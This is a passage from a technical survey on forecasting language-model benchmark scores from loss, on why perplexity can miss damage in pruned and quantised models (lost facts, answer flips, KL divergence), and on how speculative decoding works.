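| C4 | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% | 3% |

### Loss on the correct answer

Meta tried to forecast a single test when it planned Llama 3. As *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes, its researchers replaced the loss on general text with the loss on the test's correct answers. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, did the same, and define this loss in bits per byte:

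$$L_{\text{task}} = -\frac{1}{B}\log_2 p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{question})$$

where $B$ is the length of the answer in bytes. In HellaSwag, for example, the model reads the start of a description of an everyday scene, and only the tokens of the correct ending count towards the loss.

The average loss on a general corpus may be a poor guide to performance on a test of an unusual subject, because most of the corpus's tokens have nothing to do with the test. Measuring the loss on the test's correct answers avoids this problem. Dividing that loss by bytes or characters also let Meta combine results from its new models with those from the older Llama 2 models, which used a different tokeniser.

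Both groups converted the loss into accuracy with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped. For MMLU, Bhagia and colleagues' fit is

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{0.74}{1 + e^{-4.83\,(L_{\text{task}} - 0.62)}}$$

When the loss is high, this curve gives an accuracy of 26%, close to chance for four options. Accuracy rises to 41% at 0.9 bits per byte, 52% at 0.75 and 63% at 0.62, the middle of the curve, then levels off near its ceiling. The exponential curve doesn't flatten at the low-accuracy end of its useful range, so it suits an average over many tests better than a single test on which small models still score near chance.

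Meta's largest small-scale run used $10^{22}$ operations, and its flagship model, with 405 billion parameters, used 3,800 times as many. The forecast for ARC-Challenge was only slightly below the flagship's actual score. This is impressive for such a long extrapolation, but it is one test. The second step, from loss to accuracy, also relied on Llama 2 models, the largest of which was trained with about 80 times the compute of the largest small-scale run, so the researchers already knew much of that curve.

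Bhagia and colleagues tested eight benchmarks without that help. They trained 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using 1% of the compute of the two models they wanted to predict. Those were versions of OLMo 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They made each forecast twice, once from the loss on correct answers and once from the loss on C4. The table shows how many percentage points each forecast was off by:

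| Test | Questions | 7B, answer loss | 7B, C4 loss | 13B, answer loss | 13B, C4 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.6 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 | 1.7 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 3.7 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.5 | 5.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.1 | 2.5 |
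| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.1 |
| **Average** | | 3.8 | 2.0 | 4.2 | 3.5 |

The loss on general text did better on average, which counts against the argument above. Most of its advantage comes from the two ARC tests, and without them the answer loss has the lower average error for both models. Bhagia and colleagues still prefer the answer loss because it did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have the least noisy results because they have many questions. They also suspect that C4 happens to overlap with some of the tests.

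One possible warning that a forecast will fail is how much the answer loss fluctuates at the end of a small model's training. Across ten tests, this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the error in the second step. Recalculating from the published figures without one test, Winogrande, reduces the correlation to about 0.33, so the warning sign is weak.

### What the answer loss leaves out

As with rival words in speech recognition, a lower loss on the correct answer doesn't improve accuracy if the loss on a wrong one falls just as much. Bhagia and colleagues therefore tried a measure that compares the correct option with all the others. Converting this measure into accuracy produced slightly smaller errors (2.75% on average instead of 3.6%), but the complete forecasts were worse, missing by 9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model on MMLU and 10 for the larger one.

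But this measure hardly varies. On PIQA, a test of practical reasoning, a difference of less than 0.05 nats separates guessing from 83% accuracy, so a tiny error in predicting the measure becomes a large error in predicted accuracy. A good intermediate measure has to be both easy to predict and closely tied to accuracy, and the loss on the correct answer is a compromise between these two requirements.

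These forecasts also apply only when the model's answer is the option whose text it assigns the highest probability. If the prompt lists the options and the model has to answer with a letter, small models score at chance, so there is no curve to fit. For this format, Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the large models, up to halfway through training for one model and a quarter of the way through for the other. The forecasts for MMLU were then within half a point, but by that stage the developer has spent much of the training budget.

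### How many tests follow a curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to the results of Gadre and colleagues and examined all 46 tests in them one by one. Only 18 tests (39%) improved predictably, meaning that the scores fell close to a straight line once the loss had been put through a simple transformation such as an exponential. They sorted the other 28 into five patterns:

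| Pattern | Scores as the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | Get worse |
| Nonmonotonic | Improve over part of the range and get worse over another |
| Noisy | Improve overall, but with a lot of scatter |
| Trendless | Show no clear direction |
| Breakthrough | Stay flat, then rise steeply |

Breakthroughs do follow a curve, but it is a logistic one, which is hard to extrapolate from its flat part.

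The 39% is not an estimate of the share of all useful tests that loss can predict. Most of the models had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, and many of the tests were too hard for them. Their scores on MMLU, for instance, were close to chance. Some tests were also very short. Two had only 32 questions, so chance alone would typically move the score of a model that gets half of them right by about 9 percentage points. With larger models or longer tests, some of the noisy and trendless results might become smooth curves. But the tests came from a widely used collection, and a developer who picked one at random and assumed its scores would follow a smooth curve would have been wrong more often than right.

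### When the validation corpus picks the winner

The two-step forecast uses a separate curve for each training corpus because the relationship between loss and error rate depends on the corpus. For a model with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, the formulas fitted by Gadre and colleagues give a C4 loss of 2.29 nats after training on C4 and 2.46 after training on RedPajama. Despite this large gap, the predicted error rate is about 48% for both. Training on C4 makes a model better at predicting C4, but much of that advantage doesn't carry over to the tests. Gadre and colleagues warn that comparing training data by a single validation loss can be misleading.

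Lourie and colleagues found that the choice of validation corpus can reverse a comparison between training corpora. They plotted test scores against loss for models trained on C4 and on RedPajama, computing the loss first on C4 and then on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

| Test | Loss computed on C4 | Loss computed on code |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | The two training corpora give the same curve | C4 looks much better at equal loss |
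| CoQA (questions about a passage) | RedPajama looks better at equal loss | C4 looks better at equal loss |

Both columns use the same models and test scores. The change is probably because C4 contains very little code, so a model trained on it predicts code badly for its level of English. If a C4 model has the same loss on code as a RedPajama model, it is probably larger or was trained for longer, and it does better on tests in English. When C4 is the validation corpus, the RedPajama model does better at the same loss. The columns don't show which corpus a developer should buy or build, because that depends on the scores the models reach for the same compute.

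### One test in two laboratories

A curve from one laboratory may also fail to hold at another. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those in *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025), a suite of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The two groups had ten tests in common, and Lourie and colleagues computed every model's loss on C4.

On CommonsenseQA, scores rose and fell in Gadre's models but followed a clean curve in the other group's. Gadre's evaluation software offered fewer answer choices on that test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend appeared only in Gadre's models, because the other group's covered too narrow a range of losses. Prompts, the number of worked examples and model architecture also differed. A version of Gadre's software had wrong answers marked as correct for Social IQa, and Lourie and colleagues left that test out of their analysis.

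These cases weaken the claim that a given ability scales irregularly, since the irregularity may come from the measurement method. But they give a developer no more reason to expect a published curve to hold for their own model.

### Averages and smoother measures

Averages can be predictable even when single tests aren't, which is one reply to the re-analysis. The average over all 46 tests, including the irregular ones, was within 3% of Gadre and colleagues' forecast. Errors in opposite directions cancel. If forecasts for 17 tests were each off by about 10 points, independently, their average would typically be off by $10/\sqrt{17}$, or 2.4 points. Tests on which every model scores at chance level also make an average easier to predict, because their scores barely change. An average is useful for deciding whether a training run is worth its cost, but it can hide a failure in one ability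 that a product depends on.

Another reply is that the forecasts used the wrong formula. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the loss altogether and predict accuracy $Q$ directly from compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

For multiple-choice tests, the Apple researchers first rescale accuracy so that chance counts as zero. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted $A$ and $\alpha$ to the smaller runs, and predicted the larger models' scores on 12 tests. The error averaged 2.0 points and ranged from 0.5 on SciQ, a science test, to 5.6 on GSM8K. In their comparison, the direct formula was more accurate than the two-step method, which they argue accumulates the errors of both steps.

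Bhagia and colleagues had found the opposite, with average errors above 30 points when they predicted accuracy in a single step. They fitted a formula with seven constants to only 16 models, while Krajewski's formula has two constants. They also extrapolated much further, to models with roughly 80 and 200 times the compute of their largest small model. Krajewski and colleagues predicted models with at most 6.7 times the compute of those in the fit, and left out any run that scored less than 5 points above chance. Their result therefore shows that accuracy on some tests is predictable over a modest increase in compute once models have begun to improve on them, and that loss isn't always needed as an intermediate step.

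*Universal scaling law* (2026) likewise reports smooth curves on HellaSwag and several other tests, after converting accuracy to

$$\ln \frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{accuracy}}$$

where the floor is the score of a model that guesses. This stretches out the two ends of the scale, and a power law in the new units looks much like a logistic curve in the old ones. A transformation of this kind can straighten a curve, but it can't recover a trend from scores that are all at chance. For that one has to measure something other than right and wrong answers.

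### Choosing training data from small runs

Magnusson and colleagues tested both ideas on a common problem for developers, choosing between two training corpora. They trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 sizes (from 4 million to 1 billion parameters) and three random seeds. For each of the 300 possible pairs of corpora, they checked whether small models correctly predicted which corpus gave better results at 1 billion parameters, averaged over ten multiple-choice tests.

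Ranking the corpora by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better corpus in about 80% of pairs, using roughly 2% of the compute of the full-sized runs. Eight methods that fitted curves to several model sizes, including the two-step forecast, did no better for the same compute. Ranking at one size fails when one corpus overtakes another as models grow, which a good curve could in principle predict. Evidently such reversals were too rare, or the curves too inaccurate, for the extra runs to be worth their compute. Some of the remaining 20% were probably near-ties, since repeating a run with a new random seed could change its accuracy by about 2 points.

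Replacing accuracy with the average probability of the correct answer greatly improved forecasts on some tests. Small models solve almost none of the programming problems in HumanEval and MBPP, so choosing between corpora by accuracy was close to chance. The probability that a small model gives to a correct program does vary with the corpus, and ranking corpora by it raised the share of correct choices to about 80%. Across five benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag, this measure predicted the better corpus more than 80% of the time with 0.01% of the full compute.

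Measures that subtracted or divided by the probability of wrong answers brought no such benefit in the smallest models. Although accuracy depends on the wrong answers too, a very small model doesn't yet separate right answers from wrong ones, and a high probability for either may indicate that its training text covered the subject. As the models approached full size, accuracy and the measures that account for wrong answers became the better predictors.

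The smoother measure didn't help with two mathematics tests, where decisions stayed close to chance. These tests became more than 80% predictable only when the researchers also judged the full-sized models by the probability of the correct answer. This changes what is being forecast, and Magnusson and colleagues leave open whether the change is justified.

### Predicting from the loss on every token

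Averaging the loss over tokens hides how it varies from token to token. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, tested whether keeping this information improves forecasts. They replaced the fitted curve with NeuNeu, a small neural network with 19.5 million parameters. NeuNeu takes a model's test scores so far, the compute used between them, and the probabilities the model currently gives to 256,000 tokens of web text. It then predicts a range of likely scores after a given amount of further training.

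Hu and colleagues trained a neural network, NeuNeu, on 144 runs from the *DataDecide* suite and 66 tests. They then gave it the first 20% of each new run and had it predict the rest. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted to each test, even though the curves used the true future loss. When the researchers used the forecasts to pick which of two runs would end with the higher score, NeuNeu was right 76.6% of the time and the logistic curves 63.7%.

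Most of this gain has nothing to do with tokens. Hu and colleagues also trained a version without any loss as input and another with only the average over all tokens. These are the average errors on some of the tests, in percentage points:

| Test | Logistic curve | Past scores only | Past scores and average | Past scores and every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 4.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.5 |
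| ARC-Easy | 5.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| PIQA | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 3.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| BoolQ | 6.5 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

About 90% of the overall improvement came from using a flexible network and the run's own past scores, which the logistic curves don't use. The token probabilities supplied the other 10%, or less than 0.2 points. Adding the average made the forecasts worse on most tests, perhaps because the network learned links between average and accuracy that didn't hold in new models. That would fit the logistic curves' errors, which were about four times as large on unfamiliar model families as on new runs of familiar ones.

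NeuNeu needs the first fifth of the run it predicts, so it can help a developer decide whether to stop a large run early, but not whether to start one.

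## Before-and-after tests of compressed models

After training a large model, developers often make a compressed copy that is cheaper to run. They usually check the copy by comparing its perplexity with the original's on the same text, and they take a small increase as a sign that compression did little harm.

### What changes and what stays fixed

Quantisation stores a model's weights in fewer bits, typically 8, 4 or 3 instead of 16. The simplest method rounds each weight $w$ to the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

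$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{w}{s}\right), \qquad s = \frac{\max |w|}{2^{b-1}-1}$$

Here $b$ is the number of bits, and the maximum is over a group of weights that share a step size. A weight can take 255 values with 8 bits but only 15 with 4 bits. More elaborate methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use a small sample of text to limit the rounding errors that matter most. Some methods also round activations, the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs.

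Pruning removes weights. A model with 50% sparsity has half its weights set to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero, while SparseGPT and Wanda also use sample text to choose which to remove. Structured pruning removes whole components, such as attention heads, so the smaller model runs faster on ordinary hardware.

Perplexity is well suited to comparing a compressed model with the original because both share a tokeniser and training data, so on a fixed text the change in loss comes only from the compression. A rise in loss of 0.05 nats raises perplexity by about 5%. The context length must also be the same in both tests. *RSQ* (2025) notes that two well-known quantisation papers used 4,096 and 2,048 tokens for the same family of models, so their perplexities are not directly comparable.

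### What a 2026 pruning paper reports

Recent papers rarely rely on perplexity alone. *CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a structured pruning method and reports perplexity on three corpora, accuracy on 12 tasks, and how often the pruned model's answers agree with the original's. The table gives results for two models after each method removed 20% of the parameters, with perplexity measured on WikiText-2.

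| Method | Llama 8B, perplexity | Llama 8B, tasks | Mistral 24B, perplexity | Mistral 24B, tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.4 | 65.2% | 4.7 | 66.7% |
| CoCurve | 12.9 | 56.0% | 9.0 | 60.6% |
| LLM-Pruner | 13.2 | 54.5% | 25.8 | 59.2% |
| SlimLLM | 17.4 | 52.1% | 18.1 | 59.2% |
| SlimGPT | 19.2 | 49.7% | 23.1 | 57.0% |
| Wanda-sp | 20.0 | 51.7% | 14.6 | 56.6% |
| Magnitude | 20.5 | 48.1% | 33.6 | 56.8% |
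| FLAP | 20.9 | 51.1% | 17.0 | 55.5% |
| Random | 21.2 | 46.2% | 8.7 | 57.7% |

The eight methods make 28 pairs. For the Llama model, the copy with the lower perplexity had the higher task average in 25 of them. For the Mistral model, this was true of only 15, about what guessing would give. Removing components at random gave the lowest perplexity, but a lower task average than LLM-Pruner, whose perplexity was three times as high. Each average has a standard error of about 0.35 points, so some of the wrongly ordered pairs may be noise, but the averages for random removal and LLM-Pruner differ by 1.5 points.

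Perplexity was more reliable for comparing different amounts of pruning. Removing 30% instead of 20% raised perplexity and lowered the task average for all eight methods on both models.

### Where perplexity gives the right order

Banaei, Bałazy and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Offline Compression*, replaced weight matrices in BERT with approximations 3, 10 or 25 times smaller. They measured each compressed model's perplexity on blanked-out words, then fine-tuned it to recognise paraphrases and to classify the sentiment of film reviews. In most cases, the model with the lowest perplexity before fine-tuning did best afterwards. This masked perplexity is not a true code length, but here it was used only to rank versions of one model.

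*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Quantization Strategies for Large Language Models* (2024) found a strong correlation between perplexity and benchmark results among models quantized to 3 and 4 bits. The 4-bit models performed about as well as the originals despite noticeably higher perplexity.

Perplexity is also good at detecting broken models. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) examined publicly available compressed models, some of which did not work. The five broken files that the researchers scored had 27 to 5,700 times the original model's perplexity, while the 4-bit files were within about 5% of it. But high perplexity didn't always mean a model was useless, since one 3-bit copy with about six times the original's perplexity still solved 76 of 164 programming tasks.

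In *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026) rounded the activations of four models to 4 or 6 bits in various ways, then asked the models trivia questions without giving them documents to consult. They compared pairs of copies of the same model, and in 33 of 34 pairs, the copy whose perplexity rose more also lost more accuracy.

Outside those pairs, perplexity did not always track accuracy. Replacing the rounding errors in Llama-3.2-3B with random noise of the same size left perplexity the same but tripled the accuracy loss on TriviaQA.

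### Lost facts

Even when perplexity ranks the copies correctly, a small rise in perplexity can accompany a serious loss of accuracy. Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that, with the settings that gave the best perplexity, perplexity rose by 6% to 16% while accuracy on the trivia questions fell by 10% to 23%. The two percentages measure different things, so there was no reason to expect them to match. But a developer who assumed that a 10% rise in perplexity was harmless would have been wrong in these tests.

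Most of the lost facts were obscure. The copies were six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three models could recall as one that all three could. An obscure fact affects very few tokens in ordinary text, so losing it hardly changes the average loss. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) similarly found that perplexity identified unusable copies of small models but not the point where a model could no longer define rare words.

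In *Compressing LLMs*, Jaiswal, Gan and colleagues (2023) tested compressed copies of Vicuna, a family of chatbots based on LLaMA. They counted a copy as matching the original on a task if it kept at least 95% of the original's score. With the pruning methods SparseGPT and Wanda, perplexity changed little until about half of the weights had been removed. On FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, several pruning methods still matched the original with 20% to 25% of the weights removed, but none did at 30% to 35%. Quantisation to 8 bits lowered the score by 8% to 10%.

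The copies did much better when the prompt contained the information they needed. Given documents to consult, the 7-billion-parameter model matched the original up to about 40% sparsity, and the 13-billion-parameter model up to about 50%. Their news summaries also stayed close to the original's in quality, though less so for long articles. Pruning seems to have damaged the facts stored in the weights before it damaged the ability to read and write.

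Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that perplexity fails to reflect these losses, but it may reflect them in changes too small for anyone to notice. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found that all four pruning methods they tested significantly raised the perplexity of Llama-2-13B at 30% sparsity and above.

### Following instructions after pruning

Khanal and Capone (2024), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on Task-Specific Performance*, removed half the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and tested the compressed copies on 5,000 instructions with reference answers. They computed perplexity on the same examples, so a difference in subject matter can't explain a mismatch between perplexity and the test results.

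| Model | Perplexity | Answers identical to the reference | Word overlap with the reference (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.67 | 2.42% | 11.3% |
| SparseGPT | 2.71 | 0.84% | 7.4% |
| Wanda | 2.84 | 0.38% | 6.3% |
| Magnitude pruning | 6.70 | 0.60% | 4.1% |

SparseGPT raised perplexity by only 1.4% but reduced the number of identical answers by 65%, from 121 to 42 out of 5,000. The original is a base model and could barely do the task, so the 34% fall in word overlap is better evidence. That fall is still much larger than the change in perplexity.

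### Safety and bias

Xu and colleagues tested Llama-2 and Tülu-2, a version of Llama-2 tuned to follow instructions, after compressing them with four pruning and three quantisation methods. Quantisation mostly preserved the models' accuracy, toxicity and average level of bias. Pruned models began to behave very differently from the originals at about 40% sparsity.

Some safety scores improved for the wrong reason. Heavy magnitude pruning brought measured toxicity close to zero because the model no longer wrote intelligible English, and the classifier rated the nonsense as harmless. Perplexity rose sharply at the same time, so a developer who checked it would have had reason to distrust the improvement.

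Averages also hid changes for particular groups. Xu and colleagues measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. After they quantised Llama-2-13B to 8 bits, its bias score for age rose by 9.4 points and its score for combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2, while the average over all groups stayed fairly stable. Perplexity on general text doesn't show such shifts because it doesn't compare groups.

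### Changed answers at equal accuracy

Compression can change individual answers even when accuracy stays the same. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) counted flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after compression. When they quantised the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot to 4 bits, its accuracy on the 1,838 questions of PIQA did not change, but 6.1% of its answers flipped, 56 in each direction. Across six quantisation methods and seven tests, accuracy mostly stayed within 2 points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

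It may seem surprising that compression corrects almost as many answers as it spoils. Dutta and colleagues explain this by how firmly the model prefers its top answer. On MMLU, the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot gave its top option a lead of 0.76 in probability over the next option when it was right, but only 0.43 when it was wrong. Small disturbances therefore change wrong answers more easily. Their published figures for the 4-bit copy give this breakdown:

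| Change after quantisation | Share of all questions |
|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 3.2% |
| Wrong to right | 2.4% |
| Wrong to a different wrong answer | 2.4% |

Accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but 8.1% of the answers changed.

Many flips may be harmless, since a model that was guessing may guess differently after compression. To test whether users would notice the effects of compression, Dutta and colleagues had GPT-4 grade the models' answers to 80 two-part conversational prompts. The 70-billion-parameter model's grade fell from 7.43 out of 10 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the compression method. Some compressed copies of smaller models scored higher than their originals, which the researchers attribute to noise in the grading. They describe flips as a warning sign that may or may not be followed by visibly worse results.

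*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports much larger changes. In its best case, a 6-bit copy of Mistral-7B answered 31.8% of science questions differently from the original. With 3 bits, the figure was barely higher, at 33.3%. If rounding caused most of these changes, we would expect many more at 3 bits, so the cause may be something else in the comparison, such as different software for the original and the copies.

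### How gains and losses cancel within perplexity

Perplexity is an average too, so it can stay the same while a model's predictions change. In the example below, a text has four tokens, and only two tokens are possible at each position. The table gives the probability each model assigns to the actual token.

| Position | Original | Copy | Change in log-probability | KL divergence from the original |
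|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | +0.69 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | +0.69 | 0.18 |
| **Average** | | | 0 | 0.27 |

Both models give the text a probability of 0.0576, so both have a perplexity of 2.04. Both also rank the correct token first at two of the four positions, but the copy's top choice differs from the original's at all four. The KL divergence is never negative, so differences at one position can't cancel those at another. At position 1, it is $0.8\ln\frac{0.8}{0.4} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.6} = 0.33$ nats.

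How likely is such cancellation in practice? Perplexity and KL divergence are both based on the difference in log-probability between the two models, but they average it differently:

$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}\big[\ln p_{\text{orig}} - \ln p_{\text{copy}}\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{orig}}}\big[\ln p_{\text{orig}} - \ln p_{\text{copy}}\big]$$

The change in loss, $\Delta L$, is an average over the tokens in the text, while the KL divergence is an average over the tokens that the original model expects. If the text follows the original's probabilities, the two are equal, and *A KL Lens on Quantization* (2026) shows that the copy's perplexity is then the original's multiplied by $e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. The changes can therefore cancel completely only if the copy predicts some of the actual text better than the original does. In the example, the copy doubles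 the probability of every token that the original got wrong. Real compression might have a similar effect on an overconfident model by flattening its predictions.

Dutta and colleagues illustrate the weakness of perplexity by adding random noise to the log-probabilities of a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chatbot. As they increased the noise, perplexity stayed at 5.70, while the KL divergence rose from 0 to 5.67 nats and the share of correct top choices fell from 61.3% to 21.5%. The test probably exaggerates the problem, because the noisy probabilities no longer add up to 1, and rescaling them would raise the loss by about as much as the KL divergence. With the smallest noise, for which the divergence was 0.20 nats, rescaling should have raised perplexity to about 7.0. The researchers also say that it is unclear how well the noise represents compression.

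### The case for KL divergence and its limits

Developers usually want a compressed copy to behave like the original, and KL divergence directly measures how much the two models' predictions differ. Computing it requires only a text and access to both models, with no labelled answers. In Dutta and colleagues' tests, KL divergence had a rank correlation of 0.98 with flips on MMLU. *G$^2$PTQ* (2026) adds that 4-bit copies often lose so little accuracy that noise in the benchmarks hides the difference.

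KL divergence is now in regular use. llama.cpp, a widely used program for running models on personal computers, reports it along with perplexity and the share of positions where the original and compressed models have the same top token. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) uses KL divergence as its main measure of quality, computed over 147,900 predictions on WikiText-2.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) found that converting a model's outputs to a less precise number format before computing the KL divergence changed the result for 8-bit copies by 31% to 124%. The KL divergence itself was much larger for 3-bit and 4-bit copies, between 0.1 and 1 nat.

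A low divergence also doesn't identify the best of several good copies. In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested 28 quantised copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on programming, mathematics and other tasks. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with the average task score, first for all copies and then for those closest to the original.

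| Measure | Qwen, all 28 | Qwen, closest 17 | Devstral, all 41 | Devstral, closest 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | −0.72 | 0.00 | −0.86 | −0.24 |
| Ratio of perplexities | −0.68 | 0.09 | −0.87 | −0.25 |
| Same top token | 0.70 | −0.04 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

All three measures distinguished badly damaged copies from good ones, but none reliably ranked the good ones. The KL divergence predicted task scores no better than perplexity did. The contrast between the two groups is partly a result of how Nikolić and colleagues divided them, at a point below which the correlation was not significant. A narrow range of quality also weakens any correlation, as it did among released models of similar size.

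Still, they give a good reason why the divergence can't settle such close comparisons. If $v$ answers out of $N$ flip, and a fraction $f$ of those flips are improvements, then

$$\text{copy's score} = \text{original's score} + \frac{v\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

If 60 of 1,000 answers flip between right and wrong, the score falls by 2 points when 20 of the flips are improvements and rises by 2 points when 40 are. Among the copies closest to the original, KL divergence correlated with the number of flips (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral) but was only weakly related to their direction.

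Khanal and Capone's results show the same limit. They recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence, because it rose steadily with sparsity while perplexity stayed almost flat. By this measure, SparseGPT changed the model more than Wanda did at sparsities up to 50%. But at 50%, the SparseGPT copy did better on the task, and perplexity ranked the two copies correctly.

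### Damage to internal features

Researchers who study how models work often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each active on only some inputs and often corresponding to a recognisable concept. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) tested whether these features survive compression. Duan ran the original and compressed models on the same text, applied the same autoencoder to both, and counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models correlated above 0.9.

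Rounding the weights of Gemma-2-2B to 7 bits lowered perplexity by 5.6%, an apparent improvement, but 18.7% of the active features were lost. At 6 bits, 48.7% were lost. Perplexity at 6 bits was 4.0% higher than the original model's when Duan cut the text into separate blocks, but 3.5% lower when he used a sliding window.

These perplexities are suspiciously high. The original model scored 459 with separate blocks and 46 with the sliding window, while the older and smaller GPT-2 large scored 16.44 on the same collection. Different tokenisers are very unlikely to account for that gap. A flaw in the set-up could explain why rounding seemed to improve the model, so the result is weak evidence of a real improvement. In the other model, Pythia-70M, perplexity rose at every step as features were lost.

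The loss of features doesn't depend on the perplexity figures, and it matters to anyone who uses features identified in an original model to monitor a compressed copy. But Duan didn't test whether the changes affected the models' answers, and most of the features that didn't survive at 6 and 7 bits had only become less distinct.

### Reasoning models at low precision

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and recent results suggest that heavy compression harms this ability more than others. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives these scores for Qwen3-32B before and after quantisation to 2 bits:

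| Test | 16 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 95.8% | 93.3% |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 88.5% | 77.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 93.0% | 65.0% |

The smaller Qwen3-8B fell from 92.4% to 17.2% on MATH-500. At 4 bits, the damage is usually much milder. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a loss of at most 3.1 points in five models on four tests. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B mostly lost less than 4 points on reasoning tasks. It also found that compressed models tended to write longer chains of reasoning, which offsets some of the savings from compression.

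Perplexity on a fixed text is a poor test for either problem. The model predicts each token from the correct preceding text, so a mistake at one position doesn't affect the next. But when it writes its own reasoning, it has to continue from its mistakes. Suppose the chance of an error that ruins the answer rises from 1 to 2 in 10,000 tokens. The success rate would fall from 99% to 98% for 100-token answers, but from 37% to 14% for 10,000-token answers. This calculation overstates the effect because real models can notice and correct some errors.

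Training a compressed model to match the original's probabilities seems to help preserve its reasoning. *What Makes Low-Bit Quantization-Aware Training Work for Reasoning LLMs?* (2026) compared retraining 3-bit models on mathematics problems by minimising the loss on example solutions with doing so by minimising the KL divergence from the original model. Both models tested lost less accuracy with the KL method, and the difference was larger for Qwen3-4B, which had been trained to reason using reinforcement learning.

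## Draft models: does a better score mean faster generation?

Engineers use speculative decoding to generate text faster. A draft model proposes tokens, and a larger model checks each one. Because of these checks, a poor draft model wastes time but doesn't make the text worse, whereas users see the mistakes of a compressed copy that replaces the larger model. A draft model's value therefore depends on how much time it saves.

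### How speculative decoding works

A large model normally produces one token per pass, and fetching all of its weights from memory takes up most of each pass. *BASS* (2024), a study from Amazon, found that generating a single text this way used only 0.4% of a graphics processor's arithmetic capacity. Checking several tokens in one pass takes about as long as producing one, because the hardware fetches the weights only once.

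Speculative decoding uses that spare capacity. Each round has four steps:

1. The draft model generates $g$ tokens, usually one after another.
2. The large model, called the target, reads all $g$ tokens in one pass and computes its own probabilities at every position.
3. Starting from the first drafted token, the system accepts each token $x$ with probability $\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, where $p$ is the target's probability and $q$ the draft's.
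4. At the first rejection, the system discards that token and all later ones, and draws a replacement with probability proportional to $\max(p(x)-q(x), 0)$. If it accepts all $g$ tokens, it draws one more from the target's probabilities.

A round therefore adds between 1 and $g+1$ tokens to the text.

These rules reproduce the target's probabilities exactly. The draft proposes $x$ with probability $q(x)$, so the chance that the system proposes and accepts $x$ is $q(x)\min(1, p(x)/q(x))$, which equals $\min(p(x), q(x))$. The sum of $\max(p(x)-q(x), 0)$ over all tokens equals the total chance of a rejection, so replacements add exactly $\max(p(x)-q(x), 0)$ to the chance of $x$. The two contributions add up to $p(x)$.

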